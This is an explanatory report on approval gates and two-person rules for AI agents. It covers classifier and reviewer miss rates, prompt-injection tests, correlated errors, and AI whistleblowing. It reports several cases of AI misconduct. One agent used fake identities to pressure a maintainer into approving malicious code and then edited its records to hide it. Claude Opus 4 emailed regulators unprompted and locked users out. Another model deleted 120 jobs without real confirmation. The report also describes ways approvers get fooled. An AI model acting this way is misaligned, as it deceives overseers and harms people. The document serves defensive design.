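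| Ji and colleagues, whole system | 142 unauthorized actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | The 91 of these that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 0.4% in the first two rows comes from a separate set of 10,000 ordinary actions. The tests also used different versions of auto mode. Ji and colleagues published in April, before the Apollo campaign, so the current classifier might do better on their tasks. They used another Claude model to label which actions were authorized and had people check its work, so the labels are open to some dispute.

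The main difference is what the approver had to recognize. A classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands can still miss most cases where the command is normal and only the target is wrong. The PocketOS deletion was partly such a case. A company that wants to use a classifier as its second party should therefore test it on wrong targets in its own systems rather than rely on a published rate for obvious attacks.

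### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Codex normally runs in a sandbox where it can edit files in permitted folders and run local commands, but can't reach the network. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or refuses it. In April this reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. It receives the planned action and recent context. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has given sufficient authorization.

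In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, users would have received 720 requests.

OpenAI tested the reviewer mainly on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions when the test covered only running remote code, exposing secrets and uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, which matter most for a two-person rule, so the rate for these added categories alone must have been below 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse,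 and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a sandbox boundary. Codex can therefore delete everything in a folder of production data without review if a company has made that folder writable.

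The latest comparative results come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The firm tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, running 72 scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, the agent read malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, and in none against three Claude models in auto mode.

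The zero success rate for attacks under auto mode is mostly evidence about the Claude models rather than the approver. Even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Trajectory Labs had not tested that version, so the 5.83% may no longer apply.

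In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the test result of zero successful attacks. Later that month, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger got attacks past Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Even a test with no successful attacks covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

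### Persuading the approver

An agent that needs an approval can also pressure the person who gives it. *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a case from a cybersecurity test in July. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to complete its task by getting malicious code into a public open-source project.

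The project required a human maintainer to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to approve it.

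In this case, a real second party had a stake in the outcome, and the check worked. But a single case doesn't show how often maintainers refuse. AISI writes that in several of the cases it found, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

The fake identities failed, but they could make a single requester look like several independent supporters of the change. An approver should therefore count only supporters whose identities the gate has verified. Leaving the agent's explanation out of the approval request helps only if the agent cannot reach the approver another way. An agent with open internet access can find the approver's email address, so the company also has to restrict whom the agent can write to.

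## How much a second approval adds when reviewers share errors

A second approval stops fewer harmful actions when the reviewers tend to make the same errors. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of dangerous requests and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 4% of them. But two people with the same training who look at the same screen tend to miss the same requests, as do two copies of one language model, so the share that gets past both is higher than 4%.

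### The joint miss rate

Suppose an action runs only if two reviewers both approve it, and they miss shares q₁ and q₂ of the dangerous requests. For each request, let X₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 if not, and let X₂ record the same for the other reviewer. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J. The covariance of X₁ and X₂, which measures how far they move together, is J − q₁q₂. The correlation r is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(q₁(1 − q₁)) and √(q₂(1 − q₂)). Rearranging gives

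J = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of requests will both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if r, the correlation between their errors, is 0. If r is 0.5, the joint rate rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, to 12%. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same requests, so the joint rate is still 20%.

When reviewers share errors, the second reviewer catches fewer of the requests that the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 out of 100 dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, but if r is 0.5, the second catches only 8. A company that wants to know how much a second reviewer adds should therefore measure how often that reviewer catches what the first one missed, because this rate can be low even when the reviewer catches most dangerous requests overall.

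Reviewers who never speak to each other can still share errors, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 requests are obviously dangerous and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and each reviewer misses 80%. Each reviewer still misses 4 + 16 = 20 requests overall. But on average both reviewers miss about 13 of the same requests, nearly all of them subtle, which makes r about 0.56. The deletion in the opening case is subtle, because a reviewer who sees only the command and the uninformative name is likely to approve it.

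### False denials and the choice of rule

A second approver also refuses some sound actions. If two reviewers each refuse 5% of them independently, together they refuse 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Shared errors lower this figure because the reviewers often object to the same requests. If the correlation between their false denials is 0.5, they refuse about 7.4%.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing decisions when people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level. In a polyarchy, any unit can accept a project alone, even one that another unit has rejected. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A two-person rule is a hierarchy in this sense. A company has a polyarchy if each of its administrators can delete a database alone.

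In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extend the comparison to committees and work out the best committee size and level of consensus, which amounts to choosing M and N for a quorum. The table compares several rules for reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions and refuse 5% of sound ones, assuming that everyone votes and errors are independent.

| Approval needed from | Harmful actions let through | Sound actions refused |
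|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 4% | 9.75% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 36% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from any two of three reviewers does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of error, which makes it attractive for frequent requests. But a small quorum from a large pool can be worse than one reviewer. If any two of ten administrators may approve, and the agent can ask all ten, a harmful action is blocked only when at least nine refuse, and it gets through 62% of the time. The gate can prevent this by choosing the approvers itself and treating one refusal as final for that request.

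The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. Going from one reviewer to two independent ones stops another 16% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses another 4.75% of the sound ones. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, this is worthwhile if a missed harm is more than about 29 times as bad as a false denial. If the reviewers' misses are correlated with r = 0.5, the second reviewer stops only another 8% of harmful requests, and the ratio must be about 59. Losing a production database is far more than 59 times as bad as delaying a deletion, so a second reviewer can be worthwhile for deletions even if the reviewers' errors are strongly correlated. A bad file rename is not realistically even 29 times as bad as a wrongly refused one, so renames don't justify a second reviewer.

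### The overlap in Anthropic's counts

In Anthropic's tester study, people and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the results can be used to measure this overlap. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. The other entries in this table are calculated from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
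|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of the 116 that the classifier had missed. If the errors had been independent, about 100 commands (910 × 116 / 1,053) would have passed both checks, but 110 did. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Neither the testers nor the classifier had access to the other's answers, so the most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both.

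The correlation (r) is about 0.09. It can reach 1 only if both reviewers have the same miss rate, and the testers missed far more than the classifier. Even if the testers had approved every command the classifier missed, r would have been only about 0.14. A low correlation between a weak reviewer and a strong one is therefore poor evidence that they complement each other.

The joint miss rate is more informative. The classifier alone missed 11.0% and a tester alone missed 86.4%, while using both would have reduced the miss rate to 10.4%. If an engineer's approvals are mostly habit, requiring them on top of the classifier's verdict adds very little.

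### When each reviewer relies on the other

The formula takes the two miss rates as given, but people may check less carefully when they know someone else will check too. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 10% of dangerous requests. The company adds a second approver, and because each relies on the other, each now misses 35%. Even if their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, which is higher than the engineer's original 10%. If r is 0.3, the joint rate is about 19%.

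If both reviewers relax, the pair beats a lone engineer who misses 10% only if each misses less than √0.1, or about 32%. Correlation between their misses lowers that limit. If the engineer still misses only 10% and the colleague independently misses 35%, the joint miss rate is 3.5%. An inattentive second approver therefore doesn't raise the miss rate unless the first approver starts to rely on them.

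People do rely on automated partners this heavily, at least in the laboratory. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond when gauges entered a danger zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

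The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it was usually right. But the students had become much worse at catching what the aid missed, and catching those misses is the main reason to have a second reviewer. A company that measured only the total would overlook this decline.

### Two-person crews

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person would fix this. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed to announce six events and also gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted.

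Participants across all groups missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. If the two members of a pair had each missed about 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would have missed about 10%, and a difference that large would have been hard to overlook in a study of this size. Either the two people missed the same events or each paid less attention because the other was there.

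Skitka cites earlier experiments that support the second explanation. People in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. But the co-pilots in the crew study also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second person with nothing else to do might have helped more. The distraction is realistic for approvals inside a company, since an engineer who receives a deletion request is usually doing other work.

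Telling participants that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed. A company could train its approvers similarly, using examples of dangerous requests that earlier reviewers approved, though even the trained students followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions.

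### Double-checking medication

Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Many require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it, particularly to a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

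Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one in 93.5% of cases. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Almost all the others were what Westbrook and colleagues call primed checks, in which one nurse gave the second nurse information that could influence the answer. For example, a nurse might hold up a syringe and say that it contains five milligrams for the child in bed three. The colleague can then agree without working out the dose.

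Where policy required double checks, they were not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because it included so few. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were less serious. People who ask for a second opinion probably have a reason to want one, and may listen more carefully to the answer. The nurses who chose to double-check may also be more careful in general, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

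The wider research is thin. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, found that double-checking cut the odds of an error by more than half. In another, a simulation with deliberate mistakes, 54% of nurses in the single-check group noticed a wrong drug, compared with 100% in the double-check group. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%.

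The improvement in the simulation is larger than independent second checks would explain. If one nurse notices a wrong drug 54% of the time, two independent nurses should notice it about 79% of the time. The same calculation for a wrong dose gives about 17%. The samples were small, so chance may account for some of the excess. The two groups also handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care regardless of the rule.

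The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agrees that good studies are scarce but still supports independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Both positions are compatible with Westbrook's results, since the hospital in that study had a double-check policy but almost no independent double checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that anyone checked independently. It says nurses skip checks for reasons that include interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low.

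Most approval requests from AI agents are primed checks too. The approver sees the proposed action and has to find a reason to refuse it. Removing the agent's explanation from the request helps, but the proposal still suggests an answer.

### Two officials and one bribe

The studies of nurses and pilots concern honest mistakes. A two-person rule is also meant to stop dishonest acts, on the assumption that corrupting two people is harder than corrupting one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this assumption with 192 participants who played a bribery game for ten rounds. A briber offered an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled whatever the briber gave. The official could reject the bribe, take it and do nothing, or take it and pay 4 units to deliver a favour worth 16 units to the briber. Each favour cost the public 24 units,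 taken from other participants' earnings or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

When one official decided alone, 25% of the possible deals succeeded. When two officials had to agree, the rate rose to 47% if each received the full bribe and to 42% if they split it. If the two had decided independently, each accepting a quarter of the deals, the rate would have fallen to about 6%. This comparison is rough because officials were more willing to accept when the bribe was larger, but assuming independence would have wrongly predicted a decrease.

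The likely cause is that the officials could influence each other. They first answered separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's answer and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. The honest choice won only if they disagreed to the end. Schikora analysed the messages and found that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public. If the first answers had been final, each honest official could have vetoed the dishonest choice.

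Results from other experiments differ in the size and direction of the effect. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one*, put the two-person requirement on the briber's side instead. They found no effect in a single round but fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the rule increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. Participants in all these games have a reason to cheat and no job to lose, so the results are a poor guide to how often bank clerks collude. They still show that two approvers who share the gains and can talk may be easier to corrupt than one. For example, if an engineer and a colleague both earn a bonus for cutting the cloud bill, the colleague is a weak second approver for deleting a supposedly unused database.

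### Sagan on adding more guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons. A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once (common-mode error). Each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking). People may also take greater risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation).

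The crew and medication studies mainly address shirking and shared errors, but overcompensation could be just as serious for AI agents. A company might give its agent an administrator's password because someone has to approve every deletion anyway. If the agent gets around the approval step, as the PocketOS agent did with its stray key, it can do far more damage than an agent with narrow permissions could. The second approval would then have made the company less safe, even if the approvers never missed anything.

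The evidence for Sagan's argument is mostly theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under the model's assumptions, but not how common it is at real facilities. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

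An armed guard with access to the site can do harm alone, so each new guard is another possible traitor, whereas an additional approver whose consent is mandatory can only refuse. This advantage disappears if the company instead adds people to a pool from which any two may approve, because a thief then has more pairs to choose from.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, three people at Citibank and a contractor approved a payment that sent out almost 900 million dollars by mistake. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about 7.8 million dollars in interest. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described the error in a February 2021 ruling.

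The bank's software could not easily pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal, the amount borrowed, to an internal account by filling in three fields. The person who entered the payment filled in only one, and both the person who checked it and the senior manager who gave final approval believed that this was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave.

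Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, two years after the payment.

If each of the three approvers had independently missed such an error 10% of the time, all three would have missed it once in a thousand times. But they shared a false belief about how the software worked and looked at the same screen. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed too. Displaying the total amount about to leave the bank would have been more useful, because an approver could have seen that it was 900 million instead of 7.8 million without understanding the three fields.

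### Correlated errors between language models

Using language models for both approvals avoids fatigue and social pressure, but models share errors too. They are trained on much of the same text, and some are trained on other models' output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using test answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. If two models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time.

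Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, and the researchers knew of no public information that linked the two. A company that picked these two as reviewers because they had different makers would have gained almost no independence. In the study, more accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

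*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The correlations were about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

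If the same correlation applied to approvals, two models that each missed 20% of dangerous requests would both miss about 16% of them (0.04 + 0.77 × 0.16). This figure is illustrative because the paper measures how far forecasts were from outcomes, while an approver answers yes or no. An unlikely outcome also tends to make forecasters wrong together, whereas a dangerous command can often be recognized in advance. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect its successors' errors to be less correlated.

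Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weak models outvoting strong ones. But if 15 reasonably good models had made independent errors, the majority would almost always have been right.

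At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests letting any one reviewer block an action, as a two-person rule does, instead of relying on a majority to recognize the danger. But giving all 15 models a veto would be impractical, because if each independently refused 5% of sound actions, together they would block 54% of them.

All three papers measure answers to questions, and none tests models as approvers of an agent's actions. The similarity of wrong answers also matters less for approvals than for legal questions, because the only way to be wrong about a dangerous request is to approve it. For a two-person rule, it matters more whether two models are wrong about the same requests, and a company can measure that only by giving both models the same dangerous requests.

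### Making reviewers more independent

A company can start with reviewers that differ from the agent and from each other. Two copies of the agent's own model are the weakest choice. Models from different developers are a better guess, but not a reliable one, as the Google and Writer pair shows. Automated reviewers can judge thousands of recorded requests in a day at little cost, so the company can count the requests that both reviewers miss and choose the pair with the lowest joint miss rate, which may not be the pair with the best individual scores.

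Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more. In the opening case, one reviewer could receive the user's messages and the proposed command and decide whether the user asked for the deletion, while the other checked only what it would destroy. Even if the first reviewer accepted "cut our cloud bill" as consent to remove unused databases, the second would still find last night's orders. At Citibank, all three people could have misunderstood the screen in the same way and still stopped the payment if one of them had looked only at the amount leaving the bank.

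Two reviewers have separate evidence only if it comes from separate sources. If both read a log that the agent can edit, they may well rely on the same false entry, whether they are two different models or two people. The risk is greatest when someone has staged the evidence to provoke a drastic response.

Each reviewer should also answer before learning the other's decision. With a person and a classifier, the gate can withhold the classifier's verdict until the person has answered. The gate should record both first answers. If they differ, it should refuse the action or pass the decision to someone else, without inviting the two to talk until they agree. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but Schikora's officials used it to talk each other into taking bribes. If a reviewer changes an answer after a discussion, the log should keep the original.

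Blind review also keeps harmful requests from becoming too rare for the second reviewer. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and the first reviewer catches 80% of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the sound ones. If the second reviewer sees only the requests that the first approved, about one in 470 of them is harmful. A second reviewer who receives two requests a month would then wait almost 20 years, on average, to see a harmful one. If both reviewers see every request, the wait is about four years. Harmful requests are still rare enough in that case to justify planted tests, which are also easier to run when both reviewers judge the same requests.

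For the most serious actions, the second party can work out the answer before seeing the proposal, as a nurse can calculate a dose without hearing a colleague's result. The gate could ask the database engineer to list the databases the company can safely delete, then allow the deletion only of databases on both the engineer's list and the agent's. With no proposal to click through, the engineer is unlikely to name the production database out of habit. Compiling the list takes more work than answering yes or no, so this method suits a planned clean-up better than an urgent request.

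## Reports to authorities and other actions against people

When an agent wrongly reports someone to a regulator or the police, most of the harm falls on the accused, who has no part in approving the report. An employee can lose their job before anyone finds the mistake, and their reputation can't be restored from a backup as deleted data can. But refusing to send a report can also cause harm, whereas refusing a deletion is usually safe. If a report of fraud is true and is blocked, the fraud continues and harms people outside the company.

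### What tests have shown

Anthropic published the best-known example in May 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In a simulation, the model was managing information for a drug company when a user asked it a simple, loosely related question. It found evidence in the company's files that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the user could intervene, it emailed the FDA and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica. The email cited a memo and board minutes, warned that the original data was due to be destroyed on 14 November, and offered to provide testimony.

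The model's standing instructions had told it to act boldly and follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions. In other scenarios with serious wrongdoing, the model locked users out of systems. In 58 of 414 test conversations (14%), a classifier found that Opus 4 took a surprising high-impact action that nobody had directly requested, compared with 36 to 45 conversations for three other Claude models. The count includes actions other than reports to authorities, and testers designed many of the conversations to provoke extreme behaviour, so the 14% isn't a rate for ordinary office work.

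*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Agrawal and colleagues as perhaps the only one to engage directly with whistleblowing by AI systems. Agrawal and colleagues showed several models staged misconduct and found that how often they reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally substantially increased reporting, while giving it more tools and a detailed workflow reduced it. The latter result suggests that an agent with an obvious alternative is less likely to write to a regulator.

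The behaviour was still present a year later. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay supporting official reporting channels for AI systems, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic observed whistleblowing only in scenarios where the model worked inside an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm. The company called this unintended and advised against giving these models both powerful tools and access to information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. This advice is hard to follow, because any agent that reads a company's accounts might come across such information.

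Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a much larger audit, with about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenarios. One measure is whether the model treats an unverifiable claim of authority as verified. Opus 5 had the best overall results of any Anthropic model so far on this audit, but Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the testers chose.

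### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could be justified in principle, once a model has exhausted its other options. But for now it tells Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, on the grounds that Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may raise its concern in the conversation, propose an alternative or decline to continue. It may also use a reporting channel designated by someone with the authority to do so. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so an email like the one to the FDA would now break its rules.

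OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says that a model must not make it a goal of its own to enforce laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

An agent can break a written rule. Anthropic reports that in one test of Opus 5, the model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. A company that wants its agent to report only internally should also block the agent's email tool from sending to outside addresses. If the company allows outside reports, the policy gate should hold each one for approval.

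### A planted folder

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices. The finance director is investigating a purchasing officer, who responds by putting a folder of forged documents on the shared drive. The folder contains a memo in the director's name telling staff to pay inflated invoices, a spreadsheet of the payments, minutes of a board meeting that discussed them, and an email ordering staff to delete everything on Friday. The agent finds the folder and drafts a report to the regulator that names the director.

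The gate sends the draft and the folder to a second model and to the operations manager. The second model checks the arithmetic and finds that the memo, the spreadsheet and the minutes agree, which they do because one person wrote all three. The manager has ten minutes before a meeting, sees that two AI systems have reached the same conclusion, skims the memo and approves. The models and the manager have reported the folder's contents correctly, but the regulator still receives a false accusation that has all the required approvals.

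We can calculate how much their agreement is worth. Let a be the chance that a reader approves the report if the documents are genuine, and b the chance that the same reader approves if someone planted them. If n readers approve, and their individual slips are unrelated, then

odds that the documents are genuine = starting odds × (a/b)ⁿ.

Suppose four out of five such folders are genuine, so the starting odds are 4 to 1. If forgeries are good enough that readers approve planted documents as often as genuine ones, a/b is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many readers approve. Suppose also that an outside record supports 90% of genuine folders but only 10% of planted ones. If one check finds that the record supports the folder, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or about a 97% chance that the folder is genuine.

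The outside record has to come from a source that the person behind the accusation cannot edit. The purchasing officer can write to the shared drive but cannot change the bank's payment records or the company secretary's copy of the minutes. The storage system's log may also show who created the folder. The approver, or software outside the agent, should fetch these records directly, because the agent might follow a link in the folder to a second forgery.

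A cleverer forger would attach a false memo to real payments. The bank would then confirm that the money moved, but that wouldn't prove fraud. The approver could make an out-of-band call to the supplier or the outside auditor. It's better to ask what the supplier delivered and at what price than whether the director inflated the invoices. The open question doesn't suggest an answer, and it doesn't spread a rumour if the accusation is false.

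An approver who knows the organization may not need to make a call. The company secretary would know that the board didn't meet on the date in the minutes, and an experienced buyer would recognize the "inflated" prices as a fuel surcharge that every carrier added that winter. Such an approver can also catch innocent mistakes, as when an agent takes a fraud-awareness exercise or a lawyer's hypothetical for the real thing. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A convincing fake setting is not hard to make. For another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account with access to all of a fictional company's emails.

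*AIs as Whistleblowers* gives an example of careful checking. An AI system notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases. It files no report because it finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a ticket documents a fault in the old tests, and better tests have replaced them. Checking like this would prevent many false alarms. But if the engineers who made the change can also write the tickets and approve each other's work, those records are no more independent than the purchasing officer's folder.

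The planted email about Friday's deletion would make everyone feel rushed, much like the 14 November deadline in Anthropic's test. A company can remove most of that pressure by letting the agent immediately copy the files to storage that neither the accused nor the accuser can change. The files can be copied without accusing anyone, and the approver can then spend a few days on the checks.

### When the approver is implicated

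Now suppose the folder is genuine and the operations manager has been taking a share of the money. The manager refuses to approve the report and has now learned from the request exactly what the agent found and where. When a report is true, a dishonest approver is therefore worse than no approver, because the request warns the person involved.

The gate could exclude anyone the documents name, along with their superiors and subordinates. But a forger can exploit this rule by naming the honest head of compliance in the planted memo, so that the request goes to someone easier to fool. The company should choose the substitute in advance, from outside the normal chain of command, so that an accusation can't influence who judges it.

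An ordinary internal approver, such as a department head, is quick to reach and knows the business. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that human employees' disclosures inside an organization can correct misunderstandings and wrongdoing without the financial and reputational risks of going public.

An internal approver works well in the many cases where an agent has misunderstood something. But a department head may be a friend of the accused or depend on them for a job, and even an honest one may prefer to avoid a scandal.

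A compliance office has more experience with evidence and no department of its own to protect. Banks have long relied on such offices to handle suspicious transactions. In the United Kingdom, a cashier who suspects money laundering reports it to the bank's nominated officer, which fulfils the cashier's own legal duty. The nominated officer looks at the customer's other accounts and history, then decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency. Under industry guidance, this decision must not need anyone else's approval within the firm. Failing to report a suspicion is an offence, and so is tipping off the customer in a way that could harm an investigation.

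When a US national bank files a suspicious activity report, its management must promptly inform the board. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank must not tell that person but must tell every director who is not a suspect. A company could adopt nearly the same rule for reports made by its AI agents.

The bank model encourages excessive reporting, though, because banks can be penalized for failing to report but rarely for reporting unnecessarily. American institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. An agent that reads every document in a company could similarly send a small compliance office more reports than it can review. And a compliance office that answers to the chief executive offers little protection in a case like the drug trial, where the files implicated the executives and the board.

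An outside ombudsman, paid by the company but not managed by it, is harder for the accused to control. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that human whistleblowers turned to more independent, external recipients as their cases went on, and that reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of them. The 30 cases come from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so they leave out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem. The drawback of an outside ombudsman is that they know less about the company's business. Someone outside the freight company wouldn't recognize a fuel surcharge, and would have to receive confidential files to judge any report.

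The last option is to let the agent raise concerns only internally and leave any outside report to people. This is close to the rule that Anthropic now gives Claude. A person would have to decide to send the planted folder to a regulator, and responsibility would stay with someone the regulator can question. The main objection is that the agent may have nobody honest to tell. For example, if the user is the thief, raising the concern with the user would warn them. *AIs as Whistleblowers* adds that as AI systems take over more of the work inside AI companies, employees may no longer know enough about that work to notice misconduct.

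Slavkovik and colleagues propose a ladder that combines several of these options for reports about the organization that makes or deploys a system. Level 0 is internal compliance, level 1 an independent auditor and level 2 a regulator. If ℓ is the level of the channel used, a report follows the procedure when

ℓ = 0, or the case is urgent and ℓ is 1 or 2.

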